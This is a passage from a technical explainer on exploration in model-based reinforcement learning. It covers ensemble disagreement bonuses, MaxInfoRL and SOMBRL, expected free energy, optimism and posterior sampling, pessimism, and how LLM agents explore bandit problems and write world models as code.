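An ensemble can also produce informative data without an exploration bonus. The MB-MPO agent in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues, 2018) trains one policy that can adapt to any of five world models with a single small update. It then collects real data with the five adapted policies instead of the shared one.

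Each adapted policy tends to exploit the errors of its own model. This model exploitation is useful because the real results then expose those errors. Clavera and colleagues found that this "tailored" data collection improved performance by 12% on HalfCheetah and 11% on a two-legged walker, compared with collecting data using the shared policy.

Those gains are modest, and the method mostly finds overestimates. If one of the five models overrates a neglected action, the policy adapted to that model may try the action and reveal its actual effect, but if all five underrate it, none of the adapted policies has an incentive to try it.

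### Explore first, or only where it pays?

MAX and Plan2Explore spend a whole phase exploring without regard to the task. This makes sense when one model will serve many tasks or when nobody knows the task yet. But it produces a lot of data irrelevant to any given task, which may explain the poor results that Chen and colleagues got from such data on two hard tasks.

A fixed exploration phase doesn't remove the trap either. Suppose the delivery robot tries each door three times and then acts greedily. The right door has a 2.8% chance of opening at most once in those tries. The robot's estimate for that door is then 33% or lower, and it will usually settle on the left door for good. A longer phase reduces the risk but wastes more mornings in every building, including those where the robot would have chosen correctly anyway.

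The alternative is to keep adding an information bonus to the reward while the agent works on its task. The agent then explores an uncertain action only if the bonus it expects outweighs the reward it expects to lose. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches using versions of SAC. Agents that explored for the first 25% of training and then switched to the task did well on some standard tasks and failed on others.

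The most revealing tests added a small penalty for large actions. An agent that hasn't yet found the main reward learns only that moving is penalized, so it can settle on hardly moving, and the results will match its predictions. Ordinary SAC struggled with the penalty, especially on the pole-balancing and walking tasks. Agents with an exploration phase did better, but only after the researchers tuned the phase's length by hand. MaxInfoRL, which added an information bonus throughout, did best.

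### Letting the agent set the weight

An exploration bonus needs a weight, and the best value depends on the task and the stage of training. One method compared with MaxInfoRL adjusted its weight automatically, requiring the policy with the bonus to earn at least as much task reward as a policy without it. The weight quickly fell to zero, and the agent became greedy. This requirement works against exploration early in training, when exploring usually lowers task reward before raising it.

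MaxInfoRL uses a different condition. It keeps a second copy of the policy, $\bar\pi$, which follows the current policy $\pi$ with a delay, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[I_u(s,a)\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[I_u(s,a)\big],\qquad I_u(s,a)=\sum_j\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the $j$-th number it predicts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Disagreement as large as the noise adds 0.69 to the sum, while disagreement a tenth as large adds about 0.1. The weight on the bonus rises when the current policy chooses less informative actions than its delayed copy, and falls when it chooses more informative ones.

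The condition therefore stops exploration from collapsing suddenly, but it sets no absolute minimum. If the policy becomes greedy slowly enough, the copy does too, and the agent can satisfy the condition while learning very little. In practice, the method matched or beat SAC and all four exploration baselines across the team's standard tasks, with five runs each. On a simulated humanoid robot, it was slower than SAC only at learning to stand, which requires little exploration.

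MaxInfoRL is model-free and uses its ensemble only to calculate the bonus. A year later, *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) applied the same tuning to agents that learn from their world models. It adds the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted reward at each simulated step and otherwise leaves the agent unchanged.

Adding SOMBRL's bonus to Dreamer made little difference on most tasks with image inputs. It helped considerably with spinning an object and with the Atari game Venture, where ordinary Dreamer never scored. Dreamer also failed at two control tasks with added action costs, while the version with the bonus did much better on both. Dreamer explores by sampling its actions, which evidently wasn't enough for these problems.

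The team then tested the bonus on a real radio-controlled car, which had to drift into a parking position and received very little reward until it came close. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 attempts. Training without the bonus succeeded in only one of five runs, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was.

This is some of the best evidence that something like a bad bootstrap can stop a modern model-based agent, in hardware as well as in simulation. The greedy agent used the same kind of model and learning method and lacked only the bonus. Sukhija and colleagues didn't report how accurately the stuck agents' models predicted the results of standing still or of driving well, so the diagnosis is incomplete. The result also depended on the reward, since in simulation both agents did about equally well when the reward guided the car all the way.

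### Does expected free energy justify the bonus?

Expected free energy also adds information gain to a measure of success, so a deep agent that adds ensemble disagreement to its reward follows much the same rule as the combined agents in the bacterial simulation. Supporters of active inference also claim that the balance between information and goals follows from a single principle, minimising free energy.

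Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley disputed this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). Let $z$ stand for whatever the agent can't observe directly, and $o$ for a future observation. They argued that the natural way to extend free energy into the future is

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(z\mid o)-\ln P(o,z)\big],$$

whereas expected free energy is

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(z)-\ln P(o,z)\big].$$

The objective $G$ equals $F$ minus the information gain, $G=F-\mathbb{E}[\ln Q(z\mid o)-\ln Q(z)]$. An agent that minimises $G$ seeks information because the definition of $G$ subtracts this term, whereas minimising $F$ discourages exploration. Millidge and colleagues proposed another objective, which measures how far the predicted future is from the desired one and keeps the information gain.

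The criticism concerns where the formula comes from. One of the critics was Tschantz, who had named the bad bootstrap using agents that followed the formula. If an agent escapes a trap by minimising $G$, the criticism doesn't change that result. But if the formula doesn't follow from a deeper principle, it needs proofs or experiments showing that it works, as any other exploration bonus does.

### How much curiosity is enough?

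Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, supplied what they describe as the first theoretical guarantee for agents that minimise expected free energy. Their agent chooses the action $x$ that maximises $\beta I(x)-C(x)$, where $I(x)$ is its information gain, $C(x)$ is its expected cost according to the agent's beliefs, and $\beta$ is the weight on curiosity. The guarantee requires at every step that

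$$\beta\ge\min_x\frac{C(x)}{I(x)}.$$

In other words, at least one action must offer information worth its expected cost. If the agent starts with an uncertainty of $H_0$, the average probability it gives to wrong models over $T$ steps is then at most

$$\frac{\beta_{\max}H_0}{A_{\min}T},$$

where $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest weight it uses. $A_{\min}$ measures how much worse the wrong models expect the chosen actions to turn out than they really do, at the step where that difference is smallest. More curiosity than necessary makes the guarantee weaker, because the agent may spend its time on information that is expensive and not very useful.

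In the delivery robot example, this condition requires a much larger $\beta$ than the robot needs to choose the right door. Suppose getting stuck at a door has a cost of 1 and, as before, the right door is equally likely to be good (opens 90% of the time) or bad (opens 10% of the time). At first, trying the right door has an expected cost of 0.5 and gives 0.53 bits of information, so the condition requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.94. But the left door has an expected cost of 0.4 and gives no information, so the robot would choose the right door with any $\beta$ above 0.19.

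If the right door then keeps opening, the gap widens:

| Successes at the right door | Expected cost | Information gain | $\beta$ that the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 bits | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.030 bits | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.0035 bits | 29 |

After one success, the robot prefers the right door even with no curiosity. The guarantee still requires more and more curiosity, because the door will keep sticking occasionally while the robot has less and less to learn from it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be stricter than necessary and leave better schedules as an open problem.

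In practice, though, they suggest starting with a moderate weight, raising it if the information term stays too small to matter, and stopping once a further increase no longer reduces the error. In one experiment, an agent used sensors to study a plume of chemicals. It needed a larger weight when the readings were less informative about the quantity it was estimating, but too large a weight made its estimates worse. In another, an agent allocated energy in a power grid. Its losses levelled off only if the weight was large enough, and raising the weight further added to the early losses.

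*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) proposes a two-part schedule. The first part estimates how much reward the agent would have to give up for a unit of information and raises the weight when information is scarce. The second lowers the weight as the agent approaches the certainty it needs. In the robot's case, the second part would counteract the runaway values in the table.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

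All these methods depend on the model being uncertain where its predictions may be wrong. An ensemble's disagreement measures only how much its networks differ from each other, so they can agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose the delivery robot trains five networks on all its data, including the single morning when the right door stuck. Each network can fit that morning by predicting that the door never opens. If they all do, the information gain is zero, and the robot has no more reason to try the door than a greedy robot would.

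Training the networks on different samples of the data helps if some samples leave out the misleading morning, but not if the networks all generalise in the same wrong way. Networks with the same design and training method may do this by extending a pattern from familiar states to unfamiliar ones, as many players did in the beekeeping game.

Disagreement can also vanish when every candidate model is wrong. An ensemble of Esponda and Pouzo's monopolists would converge on the same wrong demand line.

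The theory behind the newer methods excludes these cases. SOMBRL's guarantee assumes *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning that, with high probability, the model's errors stay within the range it predicts. Li and colleagues warn that their results can degrade when the model is misspecified, the world changes or the agent can't observe everything relevant. Their bound also becomes useless if the agent ever takes an action for which $A_{\min}$ is zero.

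Some evidence from small problems is reassuring. On a version of the 50-state chain, Caron and colleagues compared ensembles with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that calculates its uncertainty much more exactly but needs a lot of computation when there is a lot of data. The Gaussian processes explored only slightly better. But networks have few opportunities to share a mistake on a short chain with simple rules, so the result is weak evidence about a robot that learns from images. Plan2Explore's slow response to the magenta ball, in the experiment by Kauvar and colleagues, is less reassuring.

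Random actions don't depend on the model's uncertainty, so they can occasionally test something that every network has wrongly ruled out. MaxInfoRL keeps SAC's reward for varied actions alongside its information bonus. This is partly for convenience, but it also gives some protection against confident mistakes. The protection is strongest when one or two unusual actions would expose the error, and it would be almost useless on the 50-state chain.

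## Planning on an optimistic or randomly drawn model

An information bonus rewards an agent for learning about its model, even if the knowledge could never lead to more reward. Under *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, the agent instead keeps a set of models that fit its data well enough and plans on the one that predicts the highest reward. It therefore tries an uncertain action only if that action might earn more reward than any option it already knows.

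Let $J(\pi,M)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in model $M$, and $\mathcal{M}_t$ the set of models still allowed in round $t$. The agent solves

$$(\pi_t,M_t)=\arg\max_{\pi,\;M\in\mathcal{M}_t}J(\pi,M)$$

and follows $\pi_t$. A greedy agent does the same with only one model in the set.

### Why decoys don't survive optimism

Suppose the true model $M^*$ is in the set, and $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy. The agent searched every allowed model for the highest prediction, so

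$$J(\pi_t,M_t)\ge J(\pi^*,M^*).$$

If $\pi_t$ then earns as much as $M_t$ predicted, $\pi_t$ is as good as the best policy. If it earns less, $M_t$ mispredicted its own policy's results, and the new data are evidence against $M_t$. A decoy predicts its own policy's results correctly, but it predicts less reward than the best policy would earn. As long as the true model is in the set, the agent can act on a higher prediction than the decoy's.

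The inequality also limits the agent's regret in each round to at most $J(\pi_t,M_t)-J(\pi_t,M^*)$, the amount by which its return falls short of the model's prediction. A large shortfall means the agent went somewhere the allowed models disagree, and the data it collects there reduce the disagreement.

The argument assumes that the planner can find the maximum, that the world doesn't change and that the agent can recover from a bad trial. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent never excludes the true model. An overconfident agent can get stuck just as a greedy one can. Optimism would also guarantee nothing for Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist, whose candidate models were all wrong.

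### From a biased estimate to imaginary controls

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, put the optimism into the estimate itself, to offset the pessimism of the models on which greedy controllers settle. As Mete, Singh and Kumar explain in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, the controller picks the model that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,g\big(J^*(M)\big)+\ln\mathcal{L}_t(M),$$

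where $J^*(M)$ is the best average reward possible in $M$, $g$ is any increasing positive function and $\mathcal{L}_t(M)$ is the likelihood of the data so far.

The weight $\alpha(t)$ must grow without limit, but more slowly than $t$. While the agent follows a decoy's policy, the decoy's lead over the true model stays fixed, so a growing bias eventually overcomes it. If a model mispredicts what the agent observes, the evidence against it grows in proportion to $t$ and outweighs the bias. Kumar and Becker proved that the controller's long-run average reward equals the best achievable when the true model is known.

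Researchers analysed the method's regret only decades later. Mete and colleagues report a logarithmic bound on it for problems with finitely many states and actions. In a simulation with 20 states and 20 actions, the method had clearly lower regret than two well-known alternatives. But the method requires searching for the best-scoring model, and the search procedure used in that simulation is not guaranteed to find it.

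Sutton's Dyna-Q+ gets a similar effect without a set of models. It adds $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ to the simulated reward of an action the agent last tried $n$ steps ago, where $\kappa$ is a small constant. Because the agent plans with these bonuses, it can cross several unpromising squares to reach a wall it hasn't tested for a long time. This is how Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut that plain Dyna-Q missed.

The bonus grows back after every test, which is useful if the maze changes but wastes tries if it doesn't. Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the right door opens on 90% of tries and the left on 60%. With $\kappa=0.1$, it would still indefinitely return to the left door about every 17 mornings.

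Two later algorithms, R-max and UCRL2, become less optimistic as they gather data. R-max assumes that an action gives the maximum reward until it has tried the action enough times, then uses its estimate. UCRL2 keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for every state and action, and plans with the most favourable values in each range. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) compares upper bounds on their regret. Over $T$ episodes, R-max's bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ and UCRL2's like $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from a thousand episodes to a million multiplies the first bound by about 100 and the second by about 32.

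Both methods need a table of states and actions. Curi and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks and Gaussian processes with an algorithm called H-UCRL. For each number in the next state, the model gives an average prediction $\mu$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma$. H-UCRL allows any model whose predictions stay within $\beta\sigma$ of $\mu$ everywhere, where $\beta$ sets the width of the range.

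Searching through all such functions is intractable, so H-UCRL gives the planner imaginary controls $\eta$, each between −1 and 1:

$$s'=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s)+\text{noise}.$$

The planner chooses the real action $a$ and the imaginary controls together, and the agent executes only $a$. In familiar states, $\sigma$ is small and the imaginary controls have almost no effect. In unfamiliar states, the planner can use them to choose the most favorable plausible result. An ordinary planner can solve this problem, but the imaginary controls make it larger. HalfCheetah has six real controls and needs 17 imaginary ones.

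Curi and colleagues proved that H-UCRL's average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, given a suitable Gaussian process model, smooth dynamics and calibrated uncertainty. The general regret bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with episode length. If each step doubled this factor, 50 steps would multiply the bound by about $10^{15}$, so the theorem gives little idea of how fast the agent learns in practice.

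Their experiments are more informative. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pendulum but earned no reward until the pendulum was nearly upright. It was also penalized for large actions, so doing nothing looked better than a small attempt. Without the penalty, the greedy, posterior-sampling and optimistic (H-UCRL) agents all succeeded. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy agent succeeded only sometimes, and with 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. H-UCRL also learned faster on HalfCheetah, even without an action penalty. On two robot-arm tasks whose rewards guided the arm all the way, the three agents did equally well.

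### Acting on one plausible model at a time

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and relies on chance instead of optimism. The agent gives every candidate model a probability, then repeats three steps:

1. Draw one model at random according to those probabilities.
2. Follow that model's best policy for a whole episode.
3. Update the probabilities with the results.

Keeping the same model for an episode lets the agent carry out a long plan. If it drew a new model at every step, it could wander back and forth on the 50-state chain much like a random agent.

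The small bacterial problem shows how this differs from optimism. The decoy wrongly gives running a 5% chance of success. Because the agent's one warm-up run failed, the odds favor the decoy over the true model by 19 to 1.

| Rule | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Greedy | The agent tumbles forever |
| Optimistic, keeping any model up to 100 times less likely than the best one | It runs at once |
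| Kumar and Becker's bias, with $\alpha(t)=\sqrt{t}$ and $g(J)=J$ | It runs at about step 43 |
| Posterior sampling, with equal starting probabilities | It has a 5% chance of running at each draw |

The optimistic agent has not ruled out either model, so it plans on the true one, which predicts more reward. For the biased estimator, the true model starts behind the decoy by $\ln 19\approx2.94$ in log-likelihood. The true model's best reward is 0.95, from running, and the decoy's is 0.5, from tumbling, so the agent runs once $0.45\sqrt{t}$ exceeds 2.94. Posterior sampling takes 20 draws on average to select the true model, because tumbling leaves the odds at 19 to 1 against it.

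Optimism looks best here, but its fixed cut-off is a weakness. If the next run also fails, the decoy becomes 361 times as likely as the true model, and the agent discards the true model and never runs again. The chance of this happening, now or after a later bad streak, is one in 19. A cut-off that loosens over time solves the problem. If the agent allowed any model up to $t$ times less likely than the best at step $t$, the true model would qualify again after 361 steps. The other two methods don't discard models, so a second failure only makes them wait longer. The biased estimator would run again at about step 172, and posterior sampling would have a one in 362 chance of running again at each draw.

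Neither optimism nor sampling is easy to carry out with realistic models. For linear systems such as the heater, *On Applications of Bootstrap in Continuous Space Reinforcement Learning* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2019) remedies a bad bootstrap with the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data to produce a random model. The controller fits a model, collects its prediction errors, and simulates a new history with errors drawn at random from that collection. It then fits a second model to the simulated history and acts as if that model were true. Its regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as with added noise.

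Posterior sampling is harder with neural networks. Curi and colleagues approximated it by picking one network from an ensemble of up to 100 for each episode, and were surprised by how badly this did on the pendulum. With an action cost of 0.1, ensembles of 20 or more networks solved the task in only one run out of five, and with a cost of 0.2 no ensemble solved it. The networks' one-step predictions still differed, so overconfidence alone didn't explain the failure.

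They concluded that it lacked variety over whole sequences. For example, an agent might have five networks and a route through ten doors that it has never tried. If each network has an independent 50% chance of predicting that each door is open, the chance that at least one network predicts that all ten are open is only about 0.5%. An optimistic planner can rely on a different network at every door, so it needs just one favourable prediction per door. The chance of getting one for all ten doors is 73%.

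This also shows how optimism can go too far. The planner may combine lucky predictions into a route that no single network considers possible.

### Linking the optimism to reward

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) introduces HOT-GP, an agent designed to avoid such impossible combinations. It learns to predict the next state and the reward together, including how they vary with each other. For each simulated step, it draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted range, then calculates the expected next state *given* that reward.

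A threshold sets how much of the lower part to exclude. It starts at the lowest 10% and rises to 30%, 50% or 70% during training, because early predictions are unreliable.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | HOT-GP matched SAC's final score after 250,000 steps instead of 3 million |
| Robot arm with rare rewards | HOT-GP learned much faster than MBPO, with or without action costs |
| Simple maze | HOT-GP, posterior sampling and greedy planning did equally well |
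| Harder maze with dead ends | Greedy planning failed and the most optimistic HOT-GP did best |
| Visiting valuable places on a map | HOT-GP matched the best model-free agent; H-UCRL didn't within 200,000 steps |

Optimism based on an inaccurate model can slow learning. Bayrooti and colleagues suggest that H-UCRL fell behind on the last task because it planned for rewarding states the agent couldn't reach. They also gave MBPO an optimistic reward without linking it to the next state, and this version learned less efficiently than HOT-GP. Simulating five steps at a time instead of one made HOT-GP worse, which they attribute to accumulating model errors.

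The uncertainty bonus in SOMBRL also has a link to optimism. Sukhija and colleagues proved that, with a large enough weight $\lambda$, adding it to the reward gives an upper limit on the real reward of every policy:

$$J(\pi,M^*)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

The expectation uses the average model $\mu$. The error in that model's estimate of a policy's reward is at most proportional to its uncertainty along the simulated route, and the added term is large enough to cover this error. So an uncertainty bonus can be a form of optimism, even if the planner never searches for an optimistic model.

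In tests with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and MountainCar, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL, which took about three times as much computing time. Sukhija and colleagues think H-UCRL did worse because its planning problem is hard to solve. They also added the bonus to MBPO, which then solved versions of MountainCar and pole-balancing where rewards are rare. Two greedy versions of MBPO failed, including one that averaged its predictions over an ensemble. However, they tuned $\lambda$ by experience in these tests, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

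*Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) applies the same principle to systems that change continuously rather than in steps. Its agent can plan with any sufficiently smooth model from the allowed set. The agent scores each moment by $(r+\lambda\|\sigma\|)/(1+\lambda)$, so it pursues only the task when $\lambda=0$ and only explores when $\lambda$ is very large.

*Quantile of Means* (2026) gives theoretical support to ensembles. Its agent makes several estimates of each action's value and ranks actions by a fixed quantile of those estimates. The method uses no counts or added bonus, yet achieves optimal regret bounds in problems with a fixed number of steps. Earlier methods with such guarantees usually relied on carefully constructed counts.

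### Knowing the uncertainty without acting on it

An agent can represent its uncertainty well and still fall into a bad bootstrap. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) explains that researchers began averaging over models because many models fit a small dataset, so an agent that fully trusts one of them is probably trusting the wrong one. PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, instead predicts a range of outcomes from all the dynamics that are plausible under a Gaussian process, then improves the policy's average result over those outcomes. It learned to swing up a pole on a cart from very little data. PETS does something similar with an ensemble of networks.

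Averaging makes a plan less attractive if it works in only one plausible model, so it reduces overconfidence. But it doesn't reward the agent for finding out which model is correct. Suppose the delivery robot has two networks, one giving the right-hand door a 90% chance of opening and the other 10%. The average is 50%, and the left-hand door opens 60% of the time, so the robot goes left every morning. An optimistic robot would plan on 90% and go right.

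Rothschild's patient agent also averages over models, but it may try the right door because its plan includes what it will do after learning the result. PILCO and PETS evaluate a policy or a sequence of actions as if the agent would learn nothing along the way, so information has no value in their calculations.

Curi and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a one-step task where the reward is the next state. Averaging over all plausible models then leads to the same choice as planning on the average model. In their example, the agent keeps repeating the first setting that beats its starting expectation, although a much better one exists. An optimistic agent gets close to the best setting after a few trials.

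The shape of the reward can produce some exploration by accident. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes this effect for PILCO, whose cost levels off far from the target. Suppose the reward at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$. A policy that is certain to end three units away earns 0.01. If the predicted position has the same average but a standard deviation of two units, the expected reward is 0.18, because the agent might land near the target. Close to the target, uncertainty instead lowers the expected reward. The greedy agents' failures on the pendulum show that this exploration is not always enough to overcome an action cost.

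### When pessimism is right

Vuong and Tran (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization*, use a score that includes optimism, averaging and pessimism:

$$U(\pi)=\text{mean predicted value of }\pi+c\times\text{its standard deviation}.$$

A positive $c$ makes the agent adventurous, a negative one makes it cautious, and $c=0$ gives plain averaging. In the robot example, the two networks' predictions for the right door have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so the robot tries that door if $c$ is above 0.25.

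If an agent can only learn from a fixed dataset, pessimism is the better choice. Optimism depends on real trials to expose bad predictions. Without them, an optimistic agent would settle on the policy whose value the model might overestimate most, like the planner that made a humanoid float in mid-air. A pessimistic agent chooses the policy with the best lower limit on its reward. If the limits are valid, the real reward will be at least that high.

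The same caution makes lock-in worse when the agent could gather more data. Suppose the robot is certain that the left door opens 60% of the time, and estimates 70% for the right door with a standard deviation of 20 points. A greedy robot would try the right door and learn more about it. A pessimistic robot with $c=-1$ scores the right door at 50% and stays on the left. It then gathers no data about the right door, so its uncertainty and the resulting penalty never shrink.

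An agent could collect data with an optimistic policy and use the same model to train a cautious policy for actual work. This approach is suitable only if any losses from the optimistic trials are acceptable.

### Trials that cost too much

An optimistic agent can enter dangerous situations because it doesn't know what will happen there. If its models allow a steep slope to be either a shortcut or a fatal drop, it plans on the shortcut. Curi and colleagues assume that the system returns to its starting state after each episode, which is easy in a simulator but not with a damaged robot. Faradonbeh and colleagues warn that even in linear systems, a poor choice of control can let the state grow without limit.

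A safety limit can forbid such trials, but it also leaves in place any decoy that only a forbidden trial could expose. If the slope really is a shortcut, the agent won't find out. Someone has to decide whether the possible gain is worth the risk, and a formula that counts a fatal fall as one low-reward episode will get that decision wrong.

Harmless trials can also add up to a long delay. In a building with 1,000 unfamiliar doors that might each open 95% of the time, an optimistic robot may test hundreds of them before it settles on one. It can test fewer if testing one door gives it information about the others. Otherwise, an owner who needs the robot for only a month might prefer that it settle for a mediocre door on the first day than find the best one after a year.

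The most stubborn difficulty is calibration, because neural networks don't generally give calibrated uncertainty. Engineers can correct the uncertainty estimates by checking how often real results fall within the predicted ranges, but checks that use the agent's own replay buffer provide little evidence about actions the agent avoids. If all the networks share a mistake about such an action, H-UCRL's imaginary controls can't change the prediction.

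A Gaussian process is safer in this respect because its uncertainty returns to its starting level far from the data. The distance this takes depends on a setting for how smoothly the world varies. If that setting is too smooth, the model's uncertainty will be low in places the agent has never been, and optimistic planning won't send the agent there.

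## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent built on a large language model can act in a new environment without changing the model's weights. The software around the model, often called a *harness*, puts the instructions and a record of earlier actions and results into the prompt, and the model replies with the next action. Whatever the agent has learned about the environment is in the prompt or in code the model has written. The agent is in the same loop as the delivery robot, because its earlier choices determine what is in the record and the record influences its next choice.

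### Bandits in a prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on bandit problems. In the main problem, a model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The 32 prompt designs differed in the story they told, whether they hinted at the need to explore, whether they summarised past results, whether they asked for one choice or a set of probabilities, and whether they had the model reason in writing first.

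The researchers looked for *suffix failures*, runs in which the agent, like the delivery robot, never chooses the best button again after some point. The table shows how often this happened in the last 50 rounds and how often the agent picked the button with the best record so far.

| Agent | Suffix failures | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore | 70% | 59% |
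| GPT-4, with summarised results | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, with written reasoning | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-4, with all three | 0% | 69% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |

GPT-4 had only ten runs per prompt, so the smaller differences between its rows mean little. But the basic prompt led to about as many suffix failures as the greedy algorithm, even though GPT-4 made a greedy choice in only half the rounds. Strict greediness therefore can't fully explain the failures. Choosing a button with a worse record helps only if that button is sometimes the best one.

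Only GPT-4 with all three changes explored well. Its suffix failure rate was 3% in 40 longer runs of 200 rounds each, and rose to 12% when the prompt listed raw results instead of summarising them. GPT-4 also avoided suffix failures with two prompts that asked it for probabilities, but it kept choosing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

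Average reward was a poor indicator of these failures in short runs. Over 100 rounds, the median run with the basic prompt earned more than the median run of Thompson sampling, because some runs settled on the best button early by luck. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs with that prompt had a suffix failure, and the average reward was clearly lower.

### Knowing what to explore

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems with ten buttons and 50 rounds. Even with written reasoning, the largest model (27 billion parameters) tried only 6.5 of the ten buttons on average and rarely tried a new one after the first ten rounds. The smallest model (2 billion) tried four, and tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if its reward was low.

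The researchers then told the largest model exactly how to explore. It had to calculate an upper confidence bound for each button, an optimistic estimate that is higher for buttons with fewer tries, and then pick the button with the highest bound. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when it did, it chose that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried instead of exploring.

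Training reduced the problem. After 30,000 updates of reinforcement learning on bandit rewards, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, despite falling at first. Adding a reward of 1 for trying each new button during training raised that share from 50% to 70%. Models that learned to imitate the upper-confidence-bound algorithm did about as well as the algorithm itself.

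The biggest gain without training came from making the model try every button once before choosing for itself. The largest model then nearly matched the algorithm. This result may be worse over more than 50 rounds, since the greedy algorithm in the previous experiment also tried every button once at the start and still got stuck in about half its runs.

Gemma 2 was small even for its time, so these rates can't be applied to the models of late 2026. Evidence about newer models comes mainly from games, where they do explore but sometimes commit to a theory too early.

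### World models written as code

A language model can also write its world model as a program, which a separate planner then uses to choose actions. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write two Python functions. One, $\hat T$, predicts the next state, and the other, $\hat R$, predicts the reward. The program has to meet two conditions:

- for every stored step from state $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, it predicts $\hat T(s,a)=s'$ and $\hat R(s,a,s')=r$;
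- according to the program, some sequence of actions reaches the goal and earns a positive reward.

If a program fails either condition, GPT-4 has to revise it.

In one task, the agent had to fetch a box from behind a locked door. At first it acted at random, and only turning left or right had any effect. GPT-4 wrote a program in which turning worked and every other action did nothing. That program fitted all the data, and an agent that planned with it would have had no reason to try any other action. But the box was unreachable in the program, so the program failed the second condition.

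GPT-4 then had to guess how the agent might reach the box, and the agent tested each guess by acting on it:

1. GPT-4 guessed that the agent could walk forward but overlooked the lock. The agent walked into the door and found that it was blocked.
2. GPT-4 guessed that the agent could pick up the key by standing on it. The agent couldn't step onto the key, so GPT-4 changed the program to let it pick up the key from the next square, which was right.
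3. The agent opened the door with the key, and GPT-4 corrected a detail of how doors work.
4. The agent tried to pick up the box while holding the key. This failed, and GPT-4 worked out that it had to drop the key first.

The agent learned the task within 100 actions but failed without the second condition. PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, still failed after 300 million actions.

The rule works for the same reason as optimistic planning. Suppose the world has no randomness or irreversible mistakes, there are $N$ candidate programs, including the true one, and no plan is longer than $L$ steps. Each failed plan eliminates at least one program, so the agent reaches the goal within $N\times L$ actions. Tang and colleagues state a tighter bound, but they assume in their proof that each new counterexample adds to a set of independent observations, when it could instead make older ones redundant.

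The second condition is weaker than the optimism described earlier because it requires only some route to the goal, not the best one. In Sutton's maze, a program that still has a wall where the shortcut opened would meet both conditions, because the long path still leads to the goal. The agent would test that wall only by chance, through the random actions it takes on 5% of steps.

The condition mattered most where rewards were rare. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the agent never succeeded without the condition, but with it typically completed a task in its first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that gives frequent rewards, the condition made little difference, and the agent learned a usable model from its first 50 actions either way.

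GPT-4's general knowledge also helped a great deal, since the model already associated keys with doors. The approach would be slower in a world where such associations were usually wrong. It requires a deterministic world and takes a list of objects as input instead of raw images.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, reports that world models written as code are becoming more prominent. Some systems start from written rules, so they don't depend on the agent's own exploration. Others learn from experience. For example, *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with WorldCoder, builds its world model by combining many small programs.

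### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that an agent has to work out by playing. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes the format. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Each level ends when the agent reaches a hidden goal, and the next level applies the same rules to a new layout. The games contain no randomness.

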